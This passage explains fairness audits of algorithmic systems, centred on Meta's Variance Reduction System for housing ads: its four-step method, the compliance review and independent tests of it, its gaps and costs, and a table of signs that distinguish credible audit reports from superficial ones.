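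Appeals correct individual mistakes but can widen the relative gap between groups. If a check misclassifies 100 people in one group and 200 in another, and half of the 100 appeal successfully but only a quarter of the 200 do, 50 and 150 errors remain. The second group then has three times as many errors as the first, up from twice as many. Appeals also take staff time and often require documents that poorer or undocumented families lack. They are of little use for matchmaking, because Elif doesn't know which faster server she missed.

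### Meta's system for evening out advertisements

No one seems to have published measurements of a repair in a virtual world. The best-documented repair of a similar system is Meta's Variance Reduction System, which adjusts who sees housing advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The US government had alleged that Meta's software discriminated in choosing who saw them. Meta settled in June 2022, promised a new system and paid a penalty of $115,054, then the legal maximum, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta announced that the system was live for housing advertisements in January 2023 and for US job and credit advertisements that October (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*).

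The system works in four steps:

1. It calculates each group's share of all the advertisement views that the eligible audience received in the past 30 days.
2. While an advertisement runs, it measures each group's share of that advertisement's views.
3. It adds up the differences between these shares and halves the total, which gives the "variance". If women had 50% of past views but get 60% of this advertisement's, and men get 40% instead of 50%, the variance is 10%.
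4. It raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to bring the shares closer together.

Meta takes users' gender from what they report and estimates their race from surnames and postcodes. The settlement required a variance of at most 10% by gender for 91.7% of housing advertisements with more than 1,000 views, and at most 10% by estimated race for 81% of them. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that 95.1% of these advertisements were within the limit for gender and 85.5% within the limit for estimated race from May to August 2024, so Meta met both targets.

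Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse for the job, and the Justice Department agreed. Guidehouse tested the method on artificial data, then recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied. Its figures matched Meta's exactly, which rules out arithmetic mistakes but not errors in the totals.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system independently in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They bought 36 pairs of advertisements, each with a budget of $20, and labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In the tests of gender, the variance was usually below 5% even without the system.

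The researchers couldn't see Meta's target shares, so they estimated them from the advertisements that ran with the system on. This makes those advertisements look closer to the target than they may have been. But the raw figures also changed. Black users received 60% to 65% of the views of one hair-product advertisement without the system and 43% to 44% with it.

Evening out the audience reduced the advertisements' reach by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons with the hair advertisement, fewer people in both groups saw it, an effect called levelling down. When Imana and colleagues labelled the same advertisement as a job or credit offer, Black users accounted for 55% to 60% of the views, much closer to the result without the system. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to those categories and had no legal targets to meet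 for them.

The targets also leave gaps. If 100 men see an advertisement once each and one woman sees it 100 times, its views are equal by gender, although it reached a hundred times as many men as women. The targets count advertisements instead of people, so Meta could meet them while leaving out the largest campaigns. In a sample of political advertisements, the biggest 19% accounted for about 79% of all views. There is no evidence that Meta left out the largest campaigns, but its compliance figures wouldn't show it if it had.

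*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) adds that the system ignores national origin and combinations of traits, and that a fair target shouldn't depend on how the platform distributed advertisements before. The same mistake is easy to make in a virtual world. If Roblox judged this month's servers against last month's mixture, any existing separation would become the standard. Roblox could also equalise delay by slowing down German speakers, without helping anyone.

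A simpler repair performed better in the same experiments. Imana and colleagues divided the $20 into four campaigns of $5, aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, these campaigns reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. As of June 2026, Meta's developer documentation still barred advertisers from targeting housing ads by gender, so for housing Meta would have to set up the separate campaigns for them.

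Splitting by group can leave out people whose group the platform doesn't know. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with an American state agency whose Google advertisements for small-business support had reached too many men. They treated users of unknown gender as a third group in the split, which reduced the imbalance and cost less than finer targeting would have. Users whose gender Google can't infer are more likely to be poor or non-binary, so leaving them out would have created a new disadvantage. A virtual world that guaranteed exposure by language or ethnicity would need a similar group for players who have disclosed neither.

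It is unclear whether Meta's system still operates as the settlement required. The court's oversight ended on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department, and there is no known announcement about what followed. Corpus and Koenecke, who presented their work that week, described the system as still in use. The latest compliance review the Justice Department lists is from late 2024.

### How to judge an audit report

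A credible report gives readers enough detail to check its conclusions or repeat the test. Superficial reports often have the same headings and verdict but much less evidence.

| Subject | What a credible report contains | Sign of a superficial report |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A list of the data the auditors saw, including rejected servers, and what the company withheld | "We inspected the service" |
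| Version | Dates, weights and any experiments running at the time | An undated description of "the algorithm" |
| Evidence | The auditors' own tests, or calculations from individual records | A recalculation of the company's totals |
| Groups | How the auditors identified each group, how often they were wrong and how many people they couldn't classify | One average for all users |
| Size of effects | Numbers of people, margins of error and results for the worst-served players | The percentage of games or advertisements that passed |
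| Repairs | Results for every group before and after, including who lost | A smaller gap, with no sign of whether anyone gained |
| Independence | Who chose and paid the auditors, and who could change the text | The word "independent" |

Publishing exact weights could help builders manipulate a ranking, and publishing results for very small groups could identify people. The auditors can put such details in a confidential annex for the regulator, but the public report should state what the annex contains and whether it changes any conclusion.

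Readers should also look for what the auditors couldn't establish. If Roblox kept no record of rejected servers, honest auditors would report that players with the Turkish setting had slower games and that the cause was unknown. The first European audits gave companies little reason to want this candour, because TikTok fared worst after its auditors admitted what they couldn't test. Regulators could change that by demanding the same evidence for a favourable conclusion as for an unfavourable one.
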